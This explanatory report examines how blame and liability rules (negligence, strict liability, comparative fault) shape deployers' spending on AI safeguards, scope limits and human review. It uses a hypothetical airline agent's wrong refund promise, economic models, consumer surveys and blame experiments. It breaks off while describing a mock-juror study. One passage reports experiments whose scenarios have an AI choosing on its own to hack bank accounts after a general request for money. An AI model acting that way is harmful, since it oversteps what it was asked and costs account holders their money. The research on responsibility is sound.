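# How blame for AI errors affects what deployers spend on reliability

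## Who can be blamed when an AI system errs, and what a deployer can do about errors

AI systems now answer customers' questions, process refunds and change bookings, and they sometimes make errors. When an error costs somebody money, the loss can fall on the deployer (the business that put the system to work), a company that built it, the person using it, or whoever the error hurt. The deployer decides how much testing to pay for, which tasks to give the system and how many staff to have back it up. Those decisions depend partly on what the deployer expects errors to cost, which depends on who gets the blame. Lawyers and economists therefore study liability as an influence on safety spending as well as a way to compensate people.

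### An airline's mistaken refund

A hypothetical airline sells cheap, non-refundable tickets. Customers on its website can chat with an AI agent, which, unlike a plain chatbot, can take actions such as cancelling a booking. A customer with a $1,000 ticket asks whether she can cancel for a refund. The agent replies that she can, up to the day before departure, and she cancels. The airline has never offered such a refund and refuses to pay one, so she loses $1,000.

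Three companies were involved in that reply. The developer trained the underlying AI model. The vendor built a customer-service product on the model and sold it to the airline, which is the deployer. The customer is the user, because she typed the question, and she is also the victim. If she had phoned and an airline employee had put the question to the agent for her, the employee would have been the user, and she would still have been the victim.

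The developer, the vendor, the airline and the customer could each have made the error less likely. The developer's training affects how often the model produces false statements, but the developer has never seen the airline's refund rules. The vendor decides which documents the agent consults before it replies, whether a second program checks the reply, and which settings the airline can change. The airline picked this product, supplied the refund rules (perhaps an old copy) and chose what customers may ask the agent to do. It can also still honour the promise. The customer could have done little except read the fare conditions or call, since the wrong answer came from the airline's own website. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, bases his analysis on the developer, the deployer and the potential victim, and points out that harm from an agent often depends on how careful several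 of them are.

Real airlines have similar arrangements. Ryanair worked with Cation Consulting to build an assistant that runs on an Amazon model, according to *Transforming customer service with agentic AI and Amazon Nova at Ryanair*, an account by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Air India's internal development team built its agent after Microsoft began offering OpenAI's models through its cloud, so Air India is both the deployer and the vendor. Chains can also be longer. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, adds platform providers and the makers of the tools that an agent calls. Srinivasan (2026) argues that the usual picture, in which a developer builds, a deployer integrates and a user directs, assumes a single agent, while companies can now combine agents from several providers.

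### Three meanings of "blame"

People use the word "blame" for a moral judgment, for a legal finding and for the bill.

People can make moral judgments without following any procedure, and they do not have to agree. The customer can think the airline behaved badly, her brother can think she should have read the conditions, and a stranger who sees the story online can think the AI is at fault. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), for example, reports experiments that collected such judgments, in which participants judged the AI, its user and its developer separately.

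A legal finding of fault is narrower. A court, jury or regulator decides that a particular party fell short of a legal standard, and that party must be a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation that can sue and be sued. The parties that ultimately pay are those that have lost money after all claims, insurance payouts and repayments between companies are settled.

Blame, legal fault and the financial loss can fall on three different parties. Suppose the customer blames the chatbot, a court finds the airline at fault, and the vendor has signed an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover the airline's losses. Then the vendor pays, although neither the customer nor the court blamed it. Or suppose everyone who hears the story blames the airline, but the customer bears the loss herself because she decides that $1,000 is not worth a lawsuit. Herbosch says the most basic rule of liability,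 which is often overlooked, is that a loss stays with whoever suffered it unless another rule shifts it to someone else.

The AI system itself can receive only moral blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that it cannot be a defendant under current American tort law (the law of civil wrongs) and cannot compensate anyone. Some scholars have proposed a limited legal personhood for AI agents. Herbosch objects, largely on practical grounds, that somebody would have to define the agent's legal capacity, give it property to pay from and appoint humans to represent it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask instead whether the person or company that deployed the agent authorised what it did. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may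 not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, but may still argue that other people or companies were at fault.

So if a juror would put 20% of the fault on the AI, that 20% has to go to somebody else before anyone can pay it. It may go to the airline. It may also go to the customer, who then recovers less. Nguyen and colleagues call the second outcome, or a shift onto the user, "blame leakage". (They use "blame" for jurors' findings of fault as well as in the moral sense, so their results bear mainly on the legal kind.)

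### How blame costs the airline money

Moral blame can cost a deployer money even without a lawsuit. Customers who hear about the refund may book elsewhere, or they may stop using the chat window and phone instead, which takes staff time. This loss of business and trust is the reputational penalty. The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's consumer regulator, says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that customers who lack confidence in a firm's AI services are less likely to use them.

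Damages are the sum a court orders a defendant to pay the victim, here $1,000 or a little more. The customer may have trouble winning damages for carelessness, because American courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims over purely economic losses than over injuries or damaged property, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). She might do better with a contract claim, arguing that the agent's reply was a promise that binds the airline. Tribunals have already ruled on disputes of this kind. It matters to her argument whether the airline gave the agent authority to make the promise, which Frankfurt Kurnit says a company can do through settings and permission toggles, among other ways. An airline that had switched on the agent's power to issue refunds would find it harder to deny that the agent could offer one. The airline may also have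 a contract claim against its vendor, or may have promised to cover some of the vendor's losses.

Under the British guidance, a business is responsible for its AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent. The penalty for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, so an airline with £2 billion of turnover could be fined up to £200 million. Since April 2025, the regulator has been able to both fine a business and order it to pay compensation without first going to court, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

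Volume affects all four costs. Ryanair's assistant gives about 120,000 answers a day, and AWS puts the assistant's accuracy at 94%, which implies about 7,200 inaccurate answers a day. Most presumably cause no loss, but an agent that misstates a refund rule to one customer may well misstate it to the next.

### When the airline has to pay

Under negligence, the airline pays only if it took less care than the law requires. According to the Congressional Research Service, a claimant must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed her a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused her an injury the law recognises. If the airline tested the agent properly, kept its refund rules current and watched for mistakes, and the agent still gave a wrong answer, the airline owes nothing and the customer bears the loss.

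Under strict liability the airline pays even if it did all of that. The standard example is product liability, where the seller of a defective product pays for injuries the product causes, even if nobody proves the seller was careless. Similarly, an employer can owe money for an employee's negligence on the job even if the employer wasn't careless itself. A core dispute in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* is whether companies should face strict liability for their AI agents or be liable only for negligence.

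More than one party may have been careless. Under comparative fault, the court assigns each party, including the victim, a percentage of the fault and reduces the victim's award by her own percentage. Suppose the court allows the customer's claim even though her loss is only economic, and a jury assigns 10% of the fault to her for not reading the fare conditions, 30% to the airline for supplying an old refund policy, and 60% to the vendor for selling an agent with no safeguard against making promises. Her $1,000 award would be reduced by 10%, so she would recover $900.

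Who hands over the $900 depends on another rule. If liability is several, each defendant owes only its own portion, $300 from the airline and $600 from the vendor. If liability is joint and several, she can collect the whole $900 from either one. Whichever company pays can then claim the other's portion back, a right that the Law Commission of Ontario describes under the name of contribution. As long as the vendor has money, both rules end in the same place. If the vendor is bankrupt they do not:

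| | Customer bears | Airline pays | Vendor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor can pay, either rule | $100 | $300 | $600 |
| Vendor bankrupt, several liability | $700 | $300 | $0 |
| Vendor bankrupt, joint and several liability | $100 | $900 | $0 |

A party's loss share is the fraction of the harm it ends up paying for. In the last row, the airline's loss share triples from 30% to 90%, although the jury assigns it the same fault as before. Nguyen and colleagues give a harsher example, in which a rich defendant with 1% of the fault pays $99,000 of a $100,000 loss.

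The rules differ among American states. Under contributory negligence, the older rule, the customer would recover nothing because she was 10% at fault. A common compromise bars recovery only for victims with about half the fault or more, and another applies joint and several liability only to a defendant with most of the fault. Some statutes divide a bankrupt party's share among the others in proportion to their fault, so here the airline would pay $750 and the customer would bear $250.

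### What the airline can do about errors

One response is to add safeguards, technical measures that prevent or catch errors. The airline could test the agent on thousands of questions before launch, use a second program to check each reply against the refund policy, or cap what the agent can pay out. Ryanair tested five models on 12,000 real customer questions, and an automated scoring system now evaluates every answer before the customer sees it. Safeguards take engineering time at the start and then add computing and some delay to each reply. A strict check will also block some correct answers.

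IMDA advises companies to prefer hard limits to written instructions, such as removing an agent's access to a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. That is sound advice for an agent that might wrongly send money, but it does not cover the invented case, where the damage came from a sentence. An agent with no refund tool can still write such a sentence, so the airline would need some control over the text.

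Scope restriction, which limits the tasks, data or actions open to the system, can supply that control. Southwest Airlines confines its agent to answers from an approved knowledge base. Customers who want to change a booking get a link to do it themselves on the booking site. Such limits reduce the work the agent can do. Salesforce's *Southwest Airlines® gives every traveler always-on service with Agentforce* (2026), the vendor's own account, reports that the agent resolves 45% of cases and projects savings of $6 million a year. More than half of the cases must therefore be resolved another way, and each further restriction would probably add to them.

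Southwest also uses human fallback, meaning that a person reviews the system's output or takes over when the system can't be relied on. Its agent may ask a customer to clarify a question no more than twice before the case goes to an employee, and conversations about safety or legal issues go to one immediately. Human fallback requires the deployer to pay wages and can make customers wait. A large deployer cannot have people review everything. If a person spent one minute on each of Ryanair's 120,000 daily answers, that would take 250 eight-hour shifts a day. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent work impractical at scale, and it warns that people who approve requests all day grow tired of alerts and start to trust the machine too much.

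Deployers usually mix the three. Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. An airline could sort customers' questions the same way, letting the agent answer those about baggage rules and sending any about exceptions to the refund policy to a clerk.

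The airline could also leave the agent as it is and honour occasional mistaken promises, at $1,000 each. Whether that is cheaper than checking every reply depends on how often the agent errs and how much of each loss the airline bears.

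## How the deployer's share of the loss determines what it spends

Since the 1960s, economists have studied the airline's choice between paying for mistakes and paying to prevent them, mostly as it applies to drivers and factories. Their standard model fits a deployer after two changes: the deployer may bear only part of the loss, and it may lose customers as well as pay damages.

### The accident model

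*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) begins with somebody who spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm h. The expected cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care minimizes this sum.

The level of care with the lowest total cost usually still leaves some accidents. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example in which an accident causes a loss of 100. The probability of an accident is 15% if the injurer takes no care, 10% if he spends 3 on care and 8% if he spends 6. Adding the spending to the expected loss gives totals of 15, 13 and 14, so spending 3 is best, although spending 6 would prevent more accidents.

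A deployer's own cost per request is

c(x) + s·p(x)·H + R(x)

Here x is the amount of care and c(x) its cost, s is the deployer's loss share, p(x) is the probability of an error, H is the harm an error causes, and R(x) is the expected reputational penalty. The deployer's cost is lowest when

c′(x) = −s·p′(x)·H − R′(x)

The prime marks stand for the change that comes with a little more care. The left side is the cost of the last unit of care. The right side is what that unit saves the deployer, which is the deployer's share of the harm prevented plus the business it keeps. More care lowers p and R, so the minus signs make the right side positive. As long as the left side is smaller, more care saves the deployer more than it costs.

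Someone weighing everyone's losses would set s at 1 and mostly ignore R, because customers who leave one airline usually fly with another. If R is zero, a deployer that bears half of each loss stops spending on care once another dollar would prevent less than $2 of harm.

### Three measures and what each is worth to the deployer

Suppose an AI agent handles one million requests a year and gets 1% of them wrong, and each error does $100 of harm. The 10,000 errors then do $1,000,000 of harm a year. An automated check costs $50,000 a year and prevents $400,000 of that harm. Also restricting which requests the agent handles costs another $150,000, mostly for work that staff must take back, and prevents another $300,000. Adding human review costs another $180,000 and prevents another $200,000. The remaining $100,000 of harm still occurs.

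With R at zero, the deployer gains from a measure only if s times the harm prevented exceeds the cost.

| Measure, in order | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Pays for the deployer if s exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check | $50,000 | $400,000 | 0.125 |
| Scope restriction | $150,000 | $300,000 | 0.5 |
| Human review | $180,000 | $200,000 | 0.9 |

Each of the three measures prevents more harm than it costs, so a deployer that bears the whole loss buys them all. At a loss share of 0.8, it skips human review, which leaves society only $20,000 a year worse off. At 0.3, it also skips scope restriction, and society is $170,000 a year worse off. Below 0.125, it buys nothing, and that figure rises to $520,000. A small cut in a deployer's loss share may therefore do little damage, but a large one can lead it to drop the cheapest and most useful measure.

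In the earlier case of the bankrupt vendor, the airline bore 30% of the loss under several liability and 90% under joint and several liability. An airline that foresaw the bankruptcy would buy only the check under several liability. Under joint and several liability, it would also add scope restriction, and human review would exactly break even.

Companies that share a loss can each spend too little even when the victim recovers everything. Shavell shows that if two injurers act independently under strict liability, no division of the damages gives both of them the right incentive, because each would have to bear the whole loss. If the airline and its vendor split every loss equally, scope restriction only breaks even for the airline and human review costs it money. (The vendor and the developer discount their own precautions in the same way.)

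Lost business can make up part of the difference. Suppose the deployer's loss share is 0.3, but each error also costs it $25 in future profit. Each error then costs the deployer $55 in total. Scope restriction prevents 3,000 errors, so it saves the deployer $165,000, which is more than its $150,000 price.

The size of R depends on what customers can see. Shavell finds that if they can observe how risky each firm's product is, firms take the right amount of care even without liability, because a careless firm has to charge less. If customers know only the average risk across firms, a careful firm can't charge extra for its care, so without liability no firm takes any. Airline passengers are probably closer to the second case, since they can hardly compare two chatbots' error rates before booking. People who never chose the product have even less influence. Weil (2025) points out in *The Case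 for AI Liability* that, unlike harmed users, harmed third parties have no business to take elsewhere.

### Errors that never lead to a claim

A deployer that is liable for every error pays only for those that someone makes a claim over. If 30% of errors lead to a claim, it expects to pay $30 for an error that does $100 of harm. It then acts as if its share of the loss, s, were 0.3 and buys only the automated check.

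Some customers never learn that the answer they got was wrong, and others find that a claim would cost more than it would bring in. In one of Shavell's examples, the harm is 100, a lawsuit would cost the victim 200, and the injurer could spend 1 to cut the probability of harm from 100% to 1%. Nobody sues, so the injurer spends nothing and the harm always occurs. If victims did sue, the injurer would take care, and the expected total cost of care, harm and lawsuits would be 4. Many errors by customer-service agents are probably too small to justify a suit.

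A deployer can also gain by keeping claims rare. If victims claim for 30% of errors, it pays $230,000 a year, made up of $50,000 for the check and $180,000 in damages. If it made complaining so tedious that only 10% of victims persisted, it could drop the check, pay $100,000 in damages and save $130,000.

In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed in federal court in Minnesota, the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used predictions from a program called nH Predict to deny elderly patients care that their doctors had prescribed. The program compares a patient with a database of six million others and predicts how much care the patient will need after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs also allege that over 90% of the denials were reversed on appeal, and that UnitedHealth carried on because it knew only "roughly 0.2%" of policyholders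 would appeal.

UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage. A spokesperson told the trade publication Healthcare Dive that the company bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit "has no merit". The subsidiary that built the tool calls it a guide for telling providers and families what help a patient may need, according to BenefitsPRO (2023). The case has not reached trial. In May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and seeking class-action status (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

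The 0.2% figure is weak evidence about these patients, because the plaintiffs took it from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans and the patients had Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Medicare. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, from the health-policy organisation KFF, reports that 11.5% of denied requests for advance approval were appealed that year, and 80.7% of those appeals overturned the denial. The 90% figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed, not the error rate for all denials, as Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Patients presumably challenge the denials that look most clearly wrong.

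Even on KFF's figures, only about 9% of denials were reversed. The share of wrongful denials reversed must be higher if some denials were right. An insurer also has less reason than the airline to prevent wrongful denials, because it keeps the money if nobody appeals and, if it loses an appeal, mostly pays for care it owed anyway.

One correction is to raise damages above the actual harm. If an injurer pays for only a fraction q of the harm it causes, Shavell's rule is to multiply damages by 1/q. With 30% of errors claimed, each successful claimant would receive about $333 for a $100 loss. With no measures in place, the deployer would pay 3,000 claims a year, or $1,000,000, equal to the total harm. Each error prevented would again save it $100 on average, so it would buy all three measures, provided it could pay the damages.

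American courts can make an injurer pay more than the harm by adding punitive damages, but tort law requires reprehensible or intentional conduct. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Calandrillo (2012) finds the conduct requirement unjustifiable in economic terms. An unintended chatbot error that few customers notice would meet Polinsky and Shavell's condition but probably not tort law's.

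### Negligence and strict liability

So far, the deployer has owed damages no matter how careful it was, as under strict liability. Under negligence, it can avoid them by meeting the legal standard of care. Suppose the courts require the automated check and scope restriction but not human review, and that every victim files a claim.

| Measures in place | Cost of measures | Remaining harm | Deployer's total, strict liability | Deployer's total, negligence |
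|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Check | $50,000 | $600,000 | $650,000 | $650,000 |
| Check and scope restriction | $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| All three | $380,000 | $100,000 | $480,000 | $380,000 |

Under strict liability, the deployer spends least overall by taking all three measures. Under negligence, it takes only two, because it then owes nothing for the remaining $300,000 of harm, which the victims bear. The third measure, human review, would cost it $180,000 and save it nothing.

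The gap arises because the standard is too low. Judge Learned Hand wrote in a 1947 case that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the loss it could be expected to prevent. Human review costs $180,000 and would prevent an expected loss of $200,000, so skipping it would be negligent under Hand's test. If courts required human review, the deployer would buy it, because complying would cost $380,000 and stopping at two measures would cost $500,000. Shavell's basic result is that both rules produce the right amount of care if courts set the standard correctly.

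Courts often lack the information to judge every precaution a deployer takes. They can count its reviewers, but they would struggle to find out how closely each one reads. Shavell compares this to how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which affects safety but rarely comes up in court. Strict liability gives the driver a reason to check it anyway. Weil points out that courts ask whether a driver was texting or speeding, but seldom whether he needed to drive an SUV. He expects them to ask whether an AI company followed well-established safety practices, but not whether it should have built such a system at all.

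Negligence leads deployers to take more care than strict liability does when many errors go unclaimed. If only 30% of errors lead to a claim, a strictly liable deployer buys the check alone, at a total cost of $230,000. Under negligence, it can spend $200,000 on two measures and owe nothing, which is cheaper. Scope restriction pays under negligence once the deployer bears more than 25% of the harm it causes when careless, compared with 50% under strict liability. Shavell argues more generally that damages can fall somewhat short of the harm without weakening care under negligence, because meeting the standard removes all liability.

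A strictly liable deployer also pays more claims. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' time cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. With all three measures in place, the strictly liable deployer still pays 1,000 claims totaling $100,000. Handling them at that rate would cost another $100,000, five times what society gains from the human review. A deployer that refunds mistakes through its own help desk would spend far less.

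### How much the deployer uses the system

The two rules also lead the deployer to give the agent different numbers of requests. Shavell calls this number the activity level and first set out the difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Assume that costs and errors in the example rise and fall with the number of requests. Each request then costs the deployer 20 cents in safeguards and restrictions under negligence, and 48 cents under strict liability (38 cents for care and 10 cents in expected damages).

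If the agent saves the airline 35 cents of staff time on another type of question, the airline lets it answer under negligence and gains 15 cents. Customers bear 30 cents of expected harm, so together they and the airline lose 15 cents. Under strict liability, the airline keeps such questions with its staff.

A court could in principle find a deployer careless for using the agent too much, but it would have to know what each use was worth. Restricting which tasks the agent handles blurs the distinction between care and activity level, meaning how much the agent is used. A judge who finds that the airline should have kept refund questions away from the agent has treated part of the activity level as a matter of care.

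Outside the special rules for products and employers, American courts generally impose strict liability only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Using an AI customer-service agent would probably meet neither condition. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts are wrong to require that the activity be uncommon.

### When liability is too high

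Deployers can also spend too much. Suppose a second human reviewer would cost $90,000 a year and prevent $60,000 of the last $100,000 of harm. A deployer would hire one only if it expected to pay more than 1.5 times the harm. Now suppose a court believes that 30% of errors lead to claims and so multiplies damages by 3.33, when the true figure is 60%. The deployer then pays twice the harm it causes, so it hires the second reviewer. This wastes $30,000 a year, and the deployer's cost per request rises from 48 to 55 cents. It would stop using the agent for requests where the agent is worth 50 cents, even though care and harm could total only 48 cents per request.

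Reputation can have a similar effect. In Shavell's model, customers who receive full compensation have no reason to avoid a product. In practice, a deployer might fully compensate customers for every mistake and still lose bookings because of a news story, which would make its total penalty exceed the harm.

Under negligence, uncertainty about how courts will rule can lead to waste. Shavell shows that if courts sometimes misjudge how careful a party was, parties tend to take more care than the standard requires, to guard against a mistaken verdict. Some of that spending may not improve safety. Suppose a deployer that has taken the two required measures faces a 20% chance that a court will wrongly find it careless. If damages are $300,000, its expected damages are $60,000, so it would pay up to that much for paperwork proving its diligence, even if the paperwork prevented no errors.

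Full liability for the deployer can also make users careless. Shavell notes that victims who recover their full losses regardless of what they did have no financial reason to take care. This matters little for the airline's customer, who could do almost nothing to prevent the loss, but more for an accountant who could check an AI system's figures before filing them. The usual remedy is to reduce or refuse compensation to careless users.

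Scholars disagree about how much useful deployment strict liability would prevent. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, favour it for businesses that operate AI systems, but only where the risk is severe. They argue that elsewhere it would add little safety and might curb valuable activities. Weil, writing mainly about developers, thinks such fears are overstated, because a technology as promising as AI will still attract investment when companies pay for the harm it does.

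In the basic model Weil is right, since a deployer that pays exactly for the harm gives up only the uses that are worth less to it than the combined cost of harm and care. Li and colleagues' concern is stronger when the customer gains something the deployer can't charge for. A passenger who gets an answer at 3 a.m. might value it at a dollar, while the airline saves 40 cents by not having an employee reply in the morning. The airline would switch the agent off overnight under strict liability, where each request costs it 48 cents, but leave it on under negligence, where each costs it 20 cents.

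## Whom customers, observers and mock jurors blame

The earlier worked examples assumed values for the deployer's loss share and the business it loses after each error. Both depend on how people react to an AI system's errors. Customers choose whether to come back, and jurors in American trials often divide the fault. Researchers have questioned people in both roles, mostly about hypothetical errors.

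### What consumers tell pollsters

The polling company YouGov asked more than 18,000 consumers in 17 markets who is most to blame when a company's chatbot gives wrong information. Just over half (54%) chose the company using the chatbot, and 26% chose the chatbot's developer. Only 3% chose the customer, and 3% thought nobody was to blame. The survey probably dates from early 2024. YouGov mentions a recent case in which an airline's chatbot promised a discount to a passenger with a family emergency, and a Canadian tribunal decided that case in February 2024.

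YouGov also asked whether companies should generally be responsible for wrong information from different sources. Across all markets, 71% said they should when the source is a chatbot, 76% when it is a customer-service employee and 79% when it is a website. The gap between chatbots and employees is smaller than the gap between Britain, where 81% said companies should be responsible for a chatbot's wrong information, and France, where 57% did.

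Surveys about shopping seem to give a different answer. In March 2026 the research firm Forrester asked members of its online consumer panel in the US, the UK and Canada about dealing with a brand through an answer engine, an AI service that replies to questions directly and can increasingly buy things too. When asked whom they would hold responsible if something went wrong, 44% chose the answer engine, making it the most common choice. Riskified, which sells fraud prevention to online retailers, got a similar result when it asked about unauthorised or mistaken purchases by AI. According to Chain Store Age, 50.8% of its respondents chose the AI platform, 23.2% the retailer or brand and 18.7% themselves.

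The retailers in those two surveys had not deployed the AI. Shoppers brought their own answer engine, so the company running it was the deployer. On that reading, all three surveys suggest that customers blame whichever company offers them the AI. An airline should expect more blame when the agent on its own website misreads the fare conditions than when a passenger's personal assistant does. Shoppers also seem readier to blame themselves for an agent they chose, though the survey questions differ too much for a close comparison. In return, consumers in Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* asked for spending limits and the right to approve purchases.

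### Blaming the company and leaving it

Experiments can better isolate the effect of the AI itself. Researchers describe the same failure to two groups, tell one that an AI caused it and the other that an employee did, and compare the reactions. The results of these experiments look contradictory.

In the first of three experiments in *Rage Against the Machine*, Pavone, Munzel and Meyer-Waarden (2023) compared a chatbot's failure with a human agent's. Customers blamed the company more when the chatbot failed. They saw the chatbot as having no intentions and no control over events, so they held the company responsible instead.

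Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found that people think better of a brand after an algorithm's error than after a human's. In one experiment, 403 online participants read about an investment firm. Those who read that an error had cost clients money rated the firm 4.55 on a seven-point scale if a computer program had made the error and 3.63 if a financial manager had, a gap of a little over half a standard deviation. Participants who read about no error rated the firm about the same whether it used algorithms (5.55) or employees (5.31). The error therefore lowered the firm's rating by about 1.0 point when a program made it and 1.7 points when a manager did.

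People also gave more money and advice after an algorithm's error than after a human one. Srinivasan and Abi let 157 participants donate part of their $1.50 payment to the World Health Organization through a retailer whose campaign had referred to Covid-19 as a Chinese virus. They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had. Another 233 people could write career advice for a website that had earlier given young couples harmful financial advice. They offered an average of 3.2 pieces of advice after an algorithm's mistake and 2.5 after an employee's. The effect was smaller when 251 people read about a recall of Fiat Chrysler cars. They rated the brand 4.59 after an algorithm's error and 4.17 after employees' error, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

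These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams measured different things. In the car experiment, Srinivasan and Abi asked how responsible "the source of the error" was, and participants gave the algorithm 4.53 and the employees 5.11. The researchers did not ask separately about the company and left that question for later research. A person can, without contradiction, hold a chatbot less responsible than a clerk and hold the chatbot's owner more responsible than the clerk's employer.

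One disagreement remains. Pavone and colleagues suggest that a humanlike appearance may reduce the blame on the company. Srinivasan and Abi found that humanlike features hurt the brand:

| Error | Variant of the algorithm | Brand rating after algorithm's error | Brand rating after human's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad investments (372 participants) | No name | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| | Named "Charles" | 3.74 | 3.63 |
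| Offensive posts on Twitter (310) | Ordinary algorithm | 4.76 | 4.20 |
| | Machine learning | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| University admissions (400) | Judged test scores and grades | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| | Judged personality | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Unsuitable clothes (328) | Chose alone | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| | Chose together with the customer | 3.41 | 3.48 |

In the first row of each pair, the brand does better after an algorithm's error, but in the second row that advantage disappears or, for admissions, reverses. A current AI customer-service agent learns from data, holds a conversation and often has a name, so its deployer should probably expect little leniency. But quoting a refund rule is an objective task, which should help the airline somewhat. No experiment in the series combined these features.

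The severity of the error also affects how people react. *Off the Mark* (Mueller, Kuester and von Janda, 2022) reports four studies comparing technical errors, in which the AI fails at its task, with social errors, in which the result may be technically correct but breaks a social norm. Minor social errors drew milder reactions than minor technical ones, but severe errors of either kind drew negative reactions. A wrong refund rule is a technical error, and a customer who loses $1,000 because of it is unlikely to consider it minor.

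Srinivasan and Abi also tested what a company should promise after an error. They told 368 people that Fiat Chrysler would respond to the defect with more supervision, either by managers or by technology. After an algorithm's error, the brand scored 4.13 with human supervision and 4.71 with technological supervision. After a human error, it scored 4.63 with human supervision and 4.15 with technological supervision. They advise marketers not to publicise human supervision after an algorithm fails, though they grant that it may fix the problem. If an automated check and a human reviewer are equally good, a deployer could therefore earn more goodwill by choosing the automated check.

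### Why angry customers may stay quiet

Huang (2021), in *Three Essays on Consumer Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, measured both blame and negative word of mouth. In three initial experiments, each with 115 to 123 participants, people read about a bad holiday, a poor investment portfolio or a disappointing meal plan. In all three, they were less willing to criticise the company to others if an AI had made the choices. For the holiday, willingness averaged 5.41 out of 7 when the AI had failed and 6.18 when the employee had.

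A further experiment with 198 people added questions about blame and dissatisfaction. These are the results for those who read about a ruined holiday:

| Average out of 7 | AI planned the trip | Employee planned the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to criticise the company to others | 4.37 | 5.20 |
| Blame on the company | 5.02 | 5.31 |
| Dissatisfaction | 6.14 | 6.39 |

Only the first difference, about 0.6 of a standard deviation, is statistically significant. With roughly 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in blame, so "equal blame" slightly overstates the result. Still, people who were almost as angry and blamed the firm almost as much were clearly less inclined to talk about it.

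Huang's explanation is embarrassment. The AI had picked the trip from the customer's own travel history and browsing, so criticising its taste meant partly criticising oneself. To test this, Huang told 205 people that an AI had planned the holiday using either their own data or other customers' data. After a failure, willingness to criticise was 4.32 with their own data and 5.21 with other people's, and blame on the company again barely differed. The evidence for the feeling itself is weaker, because participants whose personalised holiday had failed rated their connection to the AI at an average of only 2.45 out of 7. An airline's refund agent doesn't imitate the passenger's tastes, so the passenger would not have this reason to hold back criticism.

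Blame also doesn't always predict lost custom, because blame is about what already happened, while a customer's next booking depends on what she expects to happen and what else is on offer. A passenger might hold the airline wholly responsible for the wrong answer and fly with it again because nobody else has a direct flight. Another might blame nobody but use the phone from then on. In the deployer's cost formula, blame from a court or jury affects s, the loss share, while departures and warnings to friends affect R, the reputational penalty. A deployer has little financial reason to fix anything if its customers blame it but don't complain, sue or leave.

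### Blame when the developer is in the story

Those experiments left out the developer. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports five experiments about a chain of events in which a user instructs an AI, the AI hacks bank accounts and the account holders lose money. British and American participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so the scores didn't have to add up to a fixed total.

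The ratings depended heavily on how much the AI decided for itself. When the user ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 87 and the AI 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, they gave the user 50 and the AI 74. When the AI also chose the goal, the ratings were almost the same (49 and 73). About 50 people judged each version.

People still expected more of a human. In the third experiment, with 160 participants, the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. A human who chose to hack after a general request for money scored 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice.

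The fourth experiment, again with 160 participants, added the developer. In one version, the developer knew from testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated the developer's blame at 78, compared with 49 for the AI. They judged the developer about as harshly in the other version, where it had skipped the tests. Adding the developer left the AI's ratings largely unchanged but lowered the user's, significantly so when the AI had chosen to hack. Describing the AI in more detail also lowered the user's blame. When the fifth experiment split the AI into a language model that planned and a tool that acted, blame on a user who had asked only for money dropped from 50 to 28.

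This suggests that a deployer may draw blame away from itself by naming its vendor. But the stories involved bank robbery and had no deployer between the developer and the user, so we can only guess whether an airline would benefit from doing so. Participants also rated each party on a separate scale, so they could give the AI 74 without giving anyone else less, whereas a jury's percentages must add up to 100.

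### The mock-juror experiment

Nguyen and colleagues studied that conflict with 199 Americans acting as jurors. They first taught the participants what counts as legally relevant fault. A party had to show a lack of reasonable care, the harm had to be unlikely without its action, and the harm had to be foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four cases, which produced 398 records. In every case the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the AI's user and its deployer, which had also developed it:

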